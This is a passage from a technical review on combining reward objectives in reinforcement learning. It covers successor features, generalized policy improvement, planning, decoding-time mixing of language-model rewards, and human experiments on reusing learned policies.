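The commuter's preferences differ between mornings but stay the same during each trip. Successor features rely on preferences staying fixed within a trip. They are totals over the whole future, so multiplying them by today's weights applies those weights to every later reward. On the hungry morning, the best route in the example passes two cafés, and the calculation gives the food at the second the same weight as the food at the first, even though breakfast at the first would presumably reduce the commuter's appetite.

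Suppose the agent in the market example starts with weights of (1, 0), so it wants only apples. Arriving at the market switches the weights to (0, 1), while arriving at the house leaves them unchanged. At the start, the agent values the trip to the market at 0.9 and the trip to the house at 0.63, so it goes to the market. Once there, it wants only books and takes those. Under its original weights, this outcome is worth nothing, while going to the house would have been worth 0.63. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, because its later choices undo the plan that justified its earlier ones.

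Whether the trip was a mistake depends on which weights we judge it by. The books were worth 1 to the agent when it took them, or 0.9 after discounting, so the market was the better destination by the weights at that moment. But the agent was right only by luck, because it would still have set out expecting 0.9 if the weights at the market had been (0, 0.5). The books would then have been worth a discounted 0.45 by the later weights and nothing by the earlier ones, and the house would have been better by either set of weights.

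An agent whose weights change can also end up with nothing. For example, an agent might want only books when it is in an apple shop, and only apples when it is in a bookshop one step away. It would always value the goods in front of it at 0 and those next door at 0.9, so it would walk back and forth forever. Either of its old policies would have collected something. GPI's guarantee that the agent does at least as well as its old policies applies to a single fixed weight vector, and Murphy lists the need for constant preferences among the method's limitations.

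### Hunger and thirst

Models of animal learning face the same restriction. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate value function for each kind of reward and weight each one by the current drive, such as hunger:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Here *m*_i is the current strength of drive *i*. In the simulation, the component values all evaluated the same random behaviour, so their total matched the value function of an agent that had learned from the summed reward. The model performed about as well as one based on the successor representation and used much less memory.

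It also explains an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with extremely salty water. When the experimenters put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. They could do this if they had learned a separate value for salt and only had to raise its weight, whereas with a single learned value per lever they would have kept avoiding the salt lever until they tasted the salt again.

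The direct neural evidence is limited. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that some responded more to signs of food and others more to signs of juice.

Millidge and colleagues show that their total equals the ordinary value of the future only if the drives stay constant, but eating changes hunger. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an agent that values every meal by its present hunger would value three meals of size 1, one per step, at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. It would value one such meal followed by a drink worth 1 at 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. It would therefore choose the three meals, even if the first would leave it full and make the other two worthless.

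### Making context part of the state

*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* emphasises that the utility of a reward depends on the animal's physiological state when it receives the reward. An agent can price rewards this way by treating the context as part of the state and giving each feature a separate copy for each context:

$$\phi_{c,k} = \begin{cases} \phi_k & \text{if the context is } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r = \sum_c \sum_k w_{c,k}\, \phi_{c,k}$$

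The longer weight vector never changes. A change of context only changes which copies are active.

The market example then has four features: apples at the market, books at the market, apples elsewhere and books elsewhere. In the version where the market halves the agent's interest in books, the features have weights 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. Going to the market for books yields 0.9 of the second feature, which is worth 0.45. Going to the house is worth 0.63, so the agent goes there.

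This removes the inconsistency because the agent uses the same reward function at the start and at the market. The optimal value of going to the market is now the discounted value of what the agent will prefer to do once there, so a plan that is best at the start remains best on arrival. GPI's guarantee also applies again. But the agent must observe enough to predict how the context will change.

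However, enlarging the state can't settle which preferences should count. The repair assumes that a reward should always be valued by the weights in force when it arrives, so with the original switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the repaired agent goes to the market for books. Someone who wants apples now and sees the later taste for books as a temptation would rather stay away. That person has to predict the later choice but judge it by the present weights, which makes the market worth 0 and the house 0.63.

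It also requires many more features. With *d* features and *C* contexts, the agent needs *dC* features, one copy of each original per context. In the option keyboard experiments, Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent may want, avoid or ignore each of *m* nutrients, which gives 3^*m* possible sets of preferences. If each set is a context and each nutrient has one feature, two nutrients need 18 features and ten need 590,490.

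The agent must also learn what happens in each context, so it loses the ability to adapt instantly, which made separate values attractive. The rats had never obtained salt while deprived of it, so a table of context-specific values would have had no entry for that situation.

When needs vary continuously, the agent can take their levels as inputs instead of relying on a list of contexts. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat collecting rewards and keeping the body stable as one problem. Dulberg and colleagues simulated agents with four internal needs and also gave them their need levels as inputs, so the agents' learned values could reflect how a meal would change what they wanted next.

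### Weights as instructions

An agent with an option keyboard changes its weights in the middle of a task without becoming inconsistent, because the weights are instructions to the lower-level policies and the reward it is trying to maximise stays fixed. The player, which chooses the weights, learns from the task's own reward what each mixture leads to, including which mixtures it will choose later.

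Alegre and colleagues show this in a driving simulation where an agent had to drive fast and keep to the right-hand lane. For the first ten steps, while that lane was occupied, the agent followed a policy that accelerated. It then switched to a second policy to move into that lane, and after another ten steps returned to the first policy to speed up again. An observer who mistook the player's choices for changes in taste might conclude that the agent had briefly lost interest in speed, although its goal never changed.

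### Scoring whole plans

An agent with a model of its environment can simulate a change of context before it happens. It predicts what it will collect and which weights will apply at that point, then values each reward with those weights. When the weights at the market are (0, 0.5), the agent needs to simulate just two steps to find that the trip is worth only 0.45.

Planning can also eliminate the optimism error. Suppose a plan consists of *n* actions followed by a policy π. Component *i* gives it the score

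$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_{i,t} + \gamma^n V_i^{\pi}(s_n)\right]$$

where *V*_i^π(*s*_n) is what component *i* expects from the state the plan reaches if the agent follows π from there. All the components score the same future, so their weighted scores add up exactly, as values under a shared policy do.

Planning is difficult because there are so many possible plans. An agent with four possible moves at each step has more than a million sequences of ten actions, so most planners look only a limited distance ahead and use learned values for the rest.

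### Cutting plans short

If the agent attaches the components' separately optimal values to the end of a short plan, each component again expects to get its own way from that point. In a deterministic problem, the plan's score exceeds the best return that it could lead to by

$$\gamma^n\left[\sum_i w_i V_i^{*}(s_n) - V^{*}(s_n)\right]$$

This is the optimism error in the final state, discounted by the length of the plan. With both weights at 1, the error is 2 − 1 = 1 at the market and 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 at the house. The table shows the highest score for each destination. The agent can wait at the market, but every action at the house ends the episode, so the best house plan with two or more actions includes dinner and scores exactly 1.08.

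| Actions in the plan | Market | House |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

The highest-scoring market plan is always to go there and wait until the plan ends. Each extra step of waiting multiplies the impossible reward of 2 by another 0.9. The house first scores higher when plans are six actions long, because the market plan is then worth 2 × 0.9⁶, or about 1.06.

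A six-action plan is still too short if the agent starts at the market. Waiting six times scores 1.06, while taking something immediately scores 1. The agent waits once, makes a new six-action plan and waits again, forever. It needs a seven-action plan to stop waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would need 69 actions, or 230 if there were also ten mutually exclusive goods instead of two. Planning reduces the optimism error, but slowly when the agent is farsighted.

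### Multi-step generalized policy improvement

In 2023, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, in *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models*, used GPI's values at the end of simulated plans instead. Their agent chooses

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\, (T^{*})^h \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

where *T*\* performs one step of lookahead:

$$(T^{*}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

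With *h* = 0 this is ordinary GPI, and as *h* grows it approaches full planning. One step is enough in the market example. The agent simulates the trip to the house and applies GPI there, which gives dinner a value of 1.2. The trip is therefore worth 1.08, and the agent takes it. Counting dinner, the plan has two actions, compared with the six that summed values required.

Lookahead works better here because GPI's values are never too high. Each *Q*^{π_i} assumes that the agent keeps following an old policy, so letting it choose the best next action can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. The same is true of every further step, and the estimate converges to the true optimum from below. An agent that acts greedily on this estimate earns at least the estimated value, by the same argument that proves the guarantee for ordinary GPI. Summed optimal values (with non-negative weights)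 converge to the optimum from above, so an agent may choose an action because of an estimated value that it can't achieve.

In practice, both the values and the model contain errors. Let ε be the largest error in the old policies' values and ε_r the largest error in predicted rewards. For any action, let the errors in the model's probabilities for the next state add up to at most ε_p, and let *v*_max be the largest absolute optimal value. The agent's value is then at least

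$$(T^{*})^h \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\gamma^h \varepsilon + \frac{1-\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_r + \gamma\, \varepsilon_p\, v_{\max}\right)\right]$$

The bracket is a weighted average of the value error ε and the model error accumulated over a plan of unlimited length, (ε_r + γε_p *v*_max)/(1 − γ). Looking further ahead shifts weight from the value error to the accumulated model error, so it reduces the penalty only if the accumulated model error is smaller than ε.

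Deeper planning lowers the penalty only if the model is very accurate. If the value error in the market example is 0.05 and the model predicts rewards perfectly, its errors in the probabilities of what happens next must add up to less than about half a percentage point. A worse model may still be worth using, because planning also raises the first term whenever it finds a better course of action, such as dinner.

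Alegre and colleagues also bound the distance from the optimal policy. Their bound includes the full penalty for differences between the new task and the old ones, however far the agent looks ahead. When the model and values are exact, the bound is looser than necessary. Each step of lookahead multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so *h* steps reduce that penalty by a factor of γ^*h* as well.

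They tested the method in three simulated environments. In a four-room grid where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time, one step of lookahead improved on GPI, and performance kept rising as they extended the lookahead to ten steps. With two steps, the method matched a planner that looked 20 steps ahead but ignored everything after that. When the researchers added random noise to the successor features, ordinary GPI failed badly at every noise level, while a long enough lookahead restored almost all of the lost performance.

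The other tests used robot arms and a learned model made up of several neural networks. Many of the test tasks had negative weights, although the agent had trained only on tasks that rewarded one feature each. The model predicted features instead of rewards, so it needed no retraining when the weights changed. In the harder task, pushing a block, planning up to five steps ahead with GPI values worked better than planning 15 steps ahead without them. Performance dipped slightly at intermediate depths, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to errors in the model, but it stayed above that of ordinary GPI throughout. The main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows with the depth of the plan.

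### Planning with policies as steps

A plan can cover more time if each of its steps is a whole policy instead of a single action. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) train a model that takes a policy and a time horizon and generates a state the agent might reach by following that policy. The model skips the steps in between, so small errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

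In their plans, the agent follows one policy and has a fixed chance α of switching to the next at each step. The probability that the task continues and the agent does not switch is β = γ(1 − α). To evaluate a plan with two policies, the planner generates a state that the first would reach, and from there a state that the second would reach. It then adds the rewards in those two states with the weights

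$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\gamma-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

and divides the result by 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance of switching, the weights are 0.18 and 0.82. If the model is accurate, this estimate is correct on average, and the method extends to any number of policies. Switching at every step turns it into ordinary planning over actions, while taking one action and then keeping a single policy forever gives GPI.

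Each score is for one specific way of behaving, so the optimism error can't arise. Several components could also score the same generated states, and their scores would add up to the score for the combined reward even if the model's predictions were wrong.

In the experiments, a simulated four-legged "ant" navigated mazes and a robot arm moved up to four cubes. The planner generated hundreds of candidate sequences, began the best one and planned again as needed. On the longer tasks, its success rate was on average 89 per cent higher than GPI's, in relative terms, and about three times that of planning over single actions.

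One set of policies, which imitated recorded behaviour, never completed the four-cube task without planning but completed it 76 per cent of the time with planning. The best earlier method that learned a hierarchy of policies during training succeeded 9 per cent of the time. In the largest maze, however, planning raised the imitation policies' success rate from 0 to only 3 per cent, while it raised a stronger set's rate from 42 to 79 per cent.

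Farebrother and colleagues also found that a more accurate model did not necessarily produce much better plans. A training method that kept predictions consistent across time horizons reduced long-range prediction error by up to 28 per cent, but it improved planning success by only about 5 per cent in relative terms. The plans relied mostly on horizons of 50 to 100 steps, where the simpler model already ranked the policies well enough.

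Each of these tasks had one goal, so they don't test how a planner would trade off conflicting values. Planning over policies also can't produce behaviour that none of the policies contains. In the market example, no sequence of the apple and book policies includes dinner, so the planner would go to the market, just as GPI does. Multi-step GPI finds the dinner because it considers every action along the way, including those that no old policy would choose.

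## Combining reward objectives in language models during text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The outcome of each action is certain because the token is added to the end of the text. Developers usually want the result to score well on several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and users want different balances between them. Retraining a large model for every balance takes a lot of compute. Training one model per reward and combining their outputs at each token takes less.

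A model that pursues a learned reward too hard often gets worse in ways the reward doesn't measure. Most methods therefore start from a reference model, π_ref, and penalise departures from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *y* is a complete text, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the temperature α scales the penalty. Like the entropy bonus, the penalty regularises the policy, but it favours staying close to the reference model over spreading probability evenly across actions.

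### From whole texts to single tokens

The best distribution over complete texts gives each one a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/α). Suppose π_i is the best model for reward *i* alone, with the same reference and temperature, and the weights sum to 1. Then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)\right)$$

so multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, gives exactly the best distribution for the combined reward. Choosing a complete text is a last-step decision, which leaves no later choices for the components to disagree about.

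Sampling from this product directly would mean adding it up over every possible text. Practical systems choose one token at a time instead, and for that they need the value of each candidate token *v* after the text so far, *h*:

$$Q^{*}(h,v) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(r(y)/\alpha\right) \mid h, v\right]$$

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, build their method on this known result, which requires certain outcomes. One could compute it by letting the reference model finish the text many times, averaging the exponentials of the rewards and taking the logarithm. For a combined reward, each exponential is a product. Hölder's inequality limits the average of such a product when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1:

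$$Q_w^{*} = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_i \left(e^{r_i/\alpha}\right)^{w_i}\right] \;\le\; \alpha \log \prod_i \left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_i/\alpha}\right]\right)^{w_i} = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{*}$$

Adding the values produces an optimism error here too, as it did for the robot arms. The error disappears if the difference between any two rewards is the same for every possible continuation of the text. If the weights sum to more than 1, adding can also give too low a value, as it does for two copies of the same reward, each with a weight of 1.

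### Agreement on the first token, conflict on the second

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. The paper states the example in probabilities. The rewards below produce the same probabilities at a temperature of 1 if the reference model assigns equal probability to all four texts.

| Text | First reward | Second reward | Average |
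|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then C | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| B, then D | −1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The average reward is 0 for every text, so the best policy for equal weights is the reference model, which begins with B half the time. But since exp(1.10) is about 3, each component's value is log((3 + 1/3)/2) = 0.51 for B and 0 for A. An agent that averages these values begins with B 62.5 per cent of the time. The two policies differ because each component's value for B is calculated as if the agent will then lean towards the ending that component rewards most, which is a different ending for each component.

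Now let both rewards be 0.4 for any text that begins with A, which makes A the better start. At a temperature of 0.1, the best policy begins with A 98 per cent of the time, while the combined policy begins with B 99.8 per cent of the time.

As with the dinner that neither component would eat, the separate values aren't enough to detect the mistake, because they would be the same if both rewards favoured C after B. In that case, 0.51 would be the correct value for B.

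After B, one component policy gives the two endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses these. The policies' overlap, which is the same sum as in the Rényi divergence, is 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. The error is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Kurennoy and colleagues identify this term as the counterpart, for texts of limited length, of Hunt and colleagues' divergence correction.

### Values that assume no further steering

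Two early systems used a different kind of value, which does add exactly. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer to predict the reward a partial text would earn if the frozen reference model finished it. All components then evaluate the same policy. In the two-token example, the average of 1.10 and −1.10 is 0, so both components give B the correct value.

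One system, which used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, combined a score for helpfulness and harmlessness with a negative reward for length. It generated several short blocks of text at a time and kept the one with the highest combined score. Steering by the helpfulness and harmlessness score alone made replies longer. Adding the length term prevented this, but the replies then beat the unsteered model's less often.

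In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added separately trained values for three qualities of a summary: faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this worked better than averaging the parameters of three separately trained models or training one model on the summed reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO model alternated between objectives during training and eventually collapsed on one of them.

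These values are calculated as if nobody will steer the rest of the text, which is also the weakness of Laroche and colleagues' agnostic rule. Mudgal and colleagues prove their rule optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time, and acknowledge that this is more restrictive than the objective for whole texts. Han and colleagues present the same rule as the solution for whole texts, but Zhou and colleagues refute this with a small example. One opening always earns a reward of 0.1. The other earns 1 if the text reaches a particular ending and 0 otherwise, and the reference model reaches that ending only 5 per cent of the time. The openings' values under the reference model are 0.1 and 0.05, so at low temperatures the agent takes the first. Steering the rest of the text would make the better ending more likely, so the correct value of the second opening is higher (0.70 at a temperature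 of 0.1).

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer to predict the correct value and used it to guide an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 69.1 to 78.4 per cent. Guiding the model with the reference model's values instead gave nearly the same accuracy, 77.8 per cent, but moved it more than twice as far from the reference model (a divergence of 6.39 against 2.65). If the scorer can represent the true distribution of rewards, the method provably approaches the best policy given enough data.

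These experiments had a single reward, and adding several such values would bring back the optimism error. A scorer that learned the joint distribution of several rewards could avoid the error for any weights, because it would learn that 1.10 on one reward always comes with −1.10 on the other. But it would have to be trained on texts scored on every reward, so the values would no longer be learned separately.

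### Multiplying the models' probabilities

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the product formula to each token, using probabilities from separately trained models. If a model is optimal for its reward, its log-probability for a token is the reference model's log-probability plus the token's soft value divided by α, up to a constant. Multiplying the models' probabilities is therefore equivalent to averaging their soft values, and has the same error.

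Shi and colleagues prove that the combination loses little if each model is nearly optimal for its own reward and stays close to the reference. However, the proof covers the product over complete texts, while the experiments chose one token at a time. They list this gap among the method's limitations. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (July 2026) makes the same step by treating the normalising terms as constant across tokens. This is right for complete texts, but for single tokens it omits the factor of 0.6 in the example.

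The method still worked fairly well. With 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, weighting the three objectives equally gave a total reward 12.8 per cent higher than averaging the models' parameters. A model retrained on the combined reward balanced harmlessness against humour better than the method did.

Shi and colleagues also combined a coding model with two larger models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45 per cent of coding problems, against 42 per cent for the coding model alone, and also did better in mathematics. With equal weights it solved 22 per cent of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. The three models came from different kinds of training, so the theory doesn't specify how to combine them.

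Mixtures (OR) are easier to build token by token than products (AND). As in Todorov's control problems, combining the separate solutions step by step is exact for OR but not for AND. To write like one model half the time and like another the other half, a system should average their next-token probabilities, weighting each model by how likely it was to have written the text so far. *Routing by Reaching* (2026) tests this kind of weighting on GFlowNets, which build objects in steps and are trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. The error stayed nearly constant as the number of objectives rose from two to five, while mixing without the weights missed the target distribution.

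### Does joint training do better?

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, trained a single token-level scorer for all objectives, with the user's weights as an input. They compared it with Shi and colleagues' method and with GenARM, which trains one scorer per objective and adds the outputs. The first number in each cell is the hypervolume, which measures how good the system's range of trade-offs is. The second number measures how well the rewards match the requested weights. Higher is better for both.

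| Guided model | Shi and colleagues | GenARM | Joint scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, two objectives | 90.0 / 2.15 | 99.3 / 0.80 | 113.4 / 2.59 |
| Alpaca 65B, two objectives | 96.6 / 2.94 | 114.8 / 1.81 | 121.7 / 3.46 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, three objectives | 42.9 / 0.92 | 44.4 / 0.93 | 82.1 / 1.42 |

The tests with two objectives used helpfulness and harmlessness, and those with three added humour. The joint scorer did best in every test, by the widest margin with three objectives, but joint training was not its only advantage. In the two-objective tests it trained for twice as many passes through the data as GenARM's scorers, and it used a new kind of adapter, the small set of weights that training changes. With an older adapter, the joint scorer reached a hypervolume of only 101.8 on the smaller Alpaca model, slightly better than GenARM's, and a match score of 1.62, worse than that of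 Shi and colleagues' separately trained models.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained one shared network with an output head for each objective, and let the user weight the heads after training. In mathematics, human values and tutoring, changing the weights shifted behaviour smoothly with little interference. The shared network may keep the heads compatible, but no theorem guarantees this.

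Models trained separately can perform poorly when combined. In *EMORL* (2025), merging token scores produced a fluency score of only 0.16, and combining the models' internal representations worked better. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when developers average the models' parameters instead of their outputs. As the coding specialist's share of the average grew, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85 per cent to below 50, and no intermediate share matched both specialists. Training each model on a mixture of objectives reduced the problem.

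Other researchers object to fixed weighted sums. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces them with a max–min game at each token, which guards against the least favourable weighting. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the objectives as parties that offer the model incentives for particular tokens. Each party's offer is at most its weighted reward and is subtracted from that party's payoff. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is unique and maximises the user's weighted score minus penalties that grow with the number of objectives. The guarantee for their algorithm is weaker. If it converges, no small change would improve any party's result.

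However, bargaining over each token doesn't remove the optimism error. In the two-token example, B scores best under both objectives at the first token, so there is nothing to bargain over until B has already been chosen.

### The size of the error in a trained model

Kurennoy and colleagues measured the error from combining two versions of a small Gemma 4 model token by token, one trained to answer GSM8K problems accurately and the other to answer them briefly. They first tested continuations of up to four tokens, starting halfway through an answer and considering only the most likely tokens. With equal weights, the combination's average divergence from the correct product was 0.0013. Over complete answers, the divergence was at least 1.64, so the answers the combination generated were, on geometric average, more than five times as likely as under the correct product.

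Their correction uses the overlap between the component policies at each token, such as the 0.6 in the example. The system generates several complete answers and multiplies the overlaps along each one. It starts with the first answer and compares it with the next, always switching if the next has a higher product and sometimes switching if it has a lower one. It then compares whichever answer it kept with the following one, and so on. In the example, one such comparison lowers the chance of beginning with B from 62.5 to 53 per cent. They prove that the resulting distribution is at least as close to the correct one as that of a common alternative, which picks one of the answers with probability proportional to its product. The models must share a vocabulary and give nonzero probability to the same texts.

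With three candidates, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and answers became 11 to 26 tokens shorter, an improvement on both objectives. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less encouraging. With 17 candidates, harmlessness rose but helpfulness fell, and the weighted score was lower at two of the three weightings tested. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns closeness to the product of the models. Those models were only approximately optimal, and their product also reflects the penalty for departing from the reference model.

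The theory also explains why adding soft values often works in language models. When the component models are close together, the divergence shrinks with the fourth power of the distance between them, so halving the distance reduces the divergence about sixteenfold. The penalty keeps the divergence small by holding separately trained models near a common reference. However, for texts that repeat the two-token conflict, the number of candidates needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with length.

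Combination thus works at the scale of Lin and colleagues' 65-billion-parameter model, at least for two objectives. The evidence that its failures come from optimism is much more limited. In the Gemma measurements, small errors build up as the component policies disagree over a long answer, as predicted. The larger failures, such as the drop in coding at equal weights, could equally come from mismatched reference models or poor training, and those experiments did not separate the causes.

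## Whether people reuse learned policies in this way

Shard theory began as an account of human values, so it matters whether people use any of these rules to combine what they have learned. The rules predict different behaviour when a person who has practised under some reward weights is given new ones.

Suppose someone has learned what to do in the market example when they want only apples and when they want only books, and now they want both equally. Full planning predicts that they will take the best route, which goes to the house for dinner. GPI, which evaluates old policies under the new weights, predicts that they will go to the market, an old route that is no longer the best. Summing the learned values also predicts that they will go to the market, but then wait forever. If they have a single learned function that takes the weights as an input, they should generalise smoothly, choosing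 much as they would under similar weights. Habit predicts that they will take the route they have practised most, whatever the weights.

### Stored predictions and stored policies

An agent that relies on successor features should adapt quickly when rewards change, but not when the routes between states change.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this in a 2017 experiment, described in the review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024). Participants learned two sequences of states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the connections between states swapped. Either change made the other starting point the better choice. Participants adapted to both changes, but significantly better to the change in rewards.

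The researchers tested whether people simply learn about rewards faster than about routes. They made a state valuable after participants had learned to avoid it. Only a reward had changed, but participants adapted about as poorly as they did to new routes. Stored predictions explain this, because they barely include states that a person avoids. The researchers concluded that people combine stored predictions with planning.

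Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, tested whether people also choose among stored policies. Participants made two choices in a row on each trial. The layout stayed the same, but the weights on the features changed, and participants saw the current weights before choosing. In the review's illustration, a person trains while hungry, with weights of (1, 0, 0), or groggy, with (0, 1, 0), and is then tested while hungry, groggy and looking for fun, with (1, 1, 1). There was only one test trial, so participants could not learn from its outcome.

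Across several experiments, participants tended to follow whichever training policy did better on the new task, even when a different policy was best. According to *Predictive representations*, which shares two authors with the study, neither full planning nor simple repetition of rewarded actions explains this. But Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* that a minority of the 2021 participants behaved more as if they had learned values with the weights as an input.

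### New prices for old gems

Hall-McMaster and colleagues adapted the task for a brain scanner. On each trial, 38 participants saw the resale prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities. Each city held a fixed number of each kind, and the profit was the total resale value of the chosen city's gems. Training used four sets of prices. One city was best for two of them, and another was best for the other two. Participants then chose cities for four new sets of prices without feedback. The best city for each new set was always one of the remaining two.

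The profits on the new lists can be calculated from the published prices and gem counts. Cities A and B were best in training.

| Prices of the three gems | City A | City B | City C | City D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

Participants chose A or B on 69 per cent of the test trials. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93 per cent of the time, so they weren't just repeating a habit. They earned an average of 147 points per choice. Choosing at random would have earned 77, always choosing the better old city 165, and always choosing the best city 180. Reusing an old policy was therefore a small mistake that lost them 10 or 20 points each time. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that people might compare all four cities if more were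 at stake.

GPI as Barreto and colleagues defined it doesn't predict this behaviour, although the researchers present it as the signature of GPI. Choosing a city ends the trial, so an agent that used GPI and knew all the gem counts would pick the best city, just as the agent at the house eats dinner. The researchers' model predicts reuse because it is limited to the cities that were best in training. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman's task is a fairer test because it involves two choices in a row, and GPI can undervalue the first.

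The evidence is mixed on whether participants knew what the other two cities held. They had visited each on about 6.5 per cent of training trials, or roughly three times per block. When the researchers asked for the gem counts after the last block, they found no reliable difference in accuracy between the cities. But participants who remembered those two cities less accurately were more likely to reuse an old policy, with a correlation of 0.49. Hall-McMaster and colleagues say that their design can't distinguish GPI from planning with an incomplete model or a noisy memory.

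An even simpler rule fits the choices fairly well: keep ignoring the third gem, which had a price of zero on every training list. Someone following this rule would choose A, B and A on the first three test lists, as the researchers' model predicts. On the fourth, they would value city D at 290 and city B at 260. Participants mostly chose as the model predicts on the first three lists and split about evenly between B and D on the fourth.

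The researchers suggest a different explanation for the fourth list, whose prices are unlike those in any training list. Some participants may have generalised from the similarity between lists, as a value function that takes the weights as an input would. The researchers also consider whether people use a shortcut, looking for the gem with the highest price and recalling a city that suited it before. Their main evidence against these alternatives comes from the brain recordings.

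### What the scanner detected

The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity during feedback to identify which city a participant had chosen. They applied it to the test trials, where chance was 25 per cent. The average evidence for the better old city was 28.1 per cent in the occipitotemporal cortex, a visual area, and 25.9 per cent in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier work links to choosing actions according to context. These effects are small but statistically reliable. In both areas, the evidence was also stronger for the better old city than for the city that was actually best.

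Someone using learned values that take the weights as an input would have to compare all four cities, so the researchers think the recordings fit reuse better. The visual area also carried some information about the less profitable old city, which someone using the highest-price shortcut would have no reason to consider.

The visual signal is stronger evidence than the prefrontal signal. It was already present when the cities appeared on the screen, and scanner signals lag brain activity by several seconds, so participants had probably begun to recall the old cities from the prices alone. Participants with a stronger visual signal also reused the better old city more often. The prefrontal signal did not show this relationship, and it disappeared when the researchers left out trials on which the participant chose the city in question, so it may have reflected the final choice more than the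 options being considered.

One central prediction failed. If people evaluate old policies using successor features, their brains should represent the gem counts that those policies lead to. The researchers expected to find these representations in the medial temporal lobe and the orbitofrontal cortex, but didn't find them in any of the four areas they examined. They had trained the classifier for gem counts on a separate memory task, which may have made it less sensitive. Participants also saw each test list five times per block, so they could have worked out each answer once and remembered it. Still, the recordings show only that people recalled previously successful cities, and don't show how people evaluated them.

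Hall-McMaster, Wittkuhn and colleagues (2026) examined a different kind of reuse in a later brain-scanning study, *Entorhinal Cortex Signals Dimensions of Past Experience That Can Be Generalized*. They taught 40 people the order of animal enclosures in one part of a zoo and tested them in another, where only some of the old sequences still applied. People were 7.7 percentage points more accurate when the old sequences applied. This shows that people can reuse part of what they know, but the study didn't test how they choose among policies.

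### Goals that no old route reaches

People can also solve tasks that their old policies can't. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, trained 100 participants per experiment to reach certain objects in a maze. They then asked them to collect a different object that was near a training route but not on it. As with the dinner in the market example, training had given participants no experience of collecting this object.

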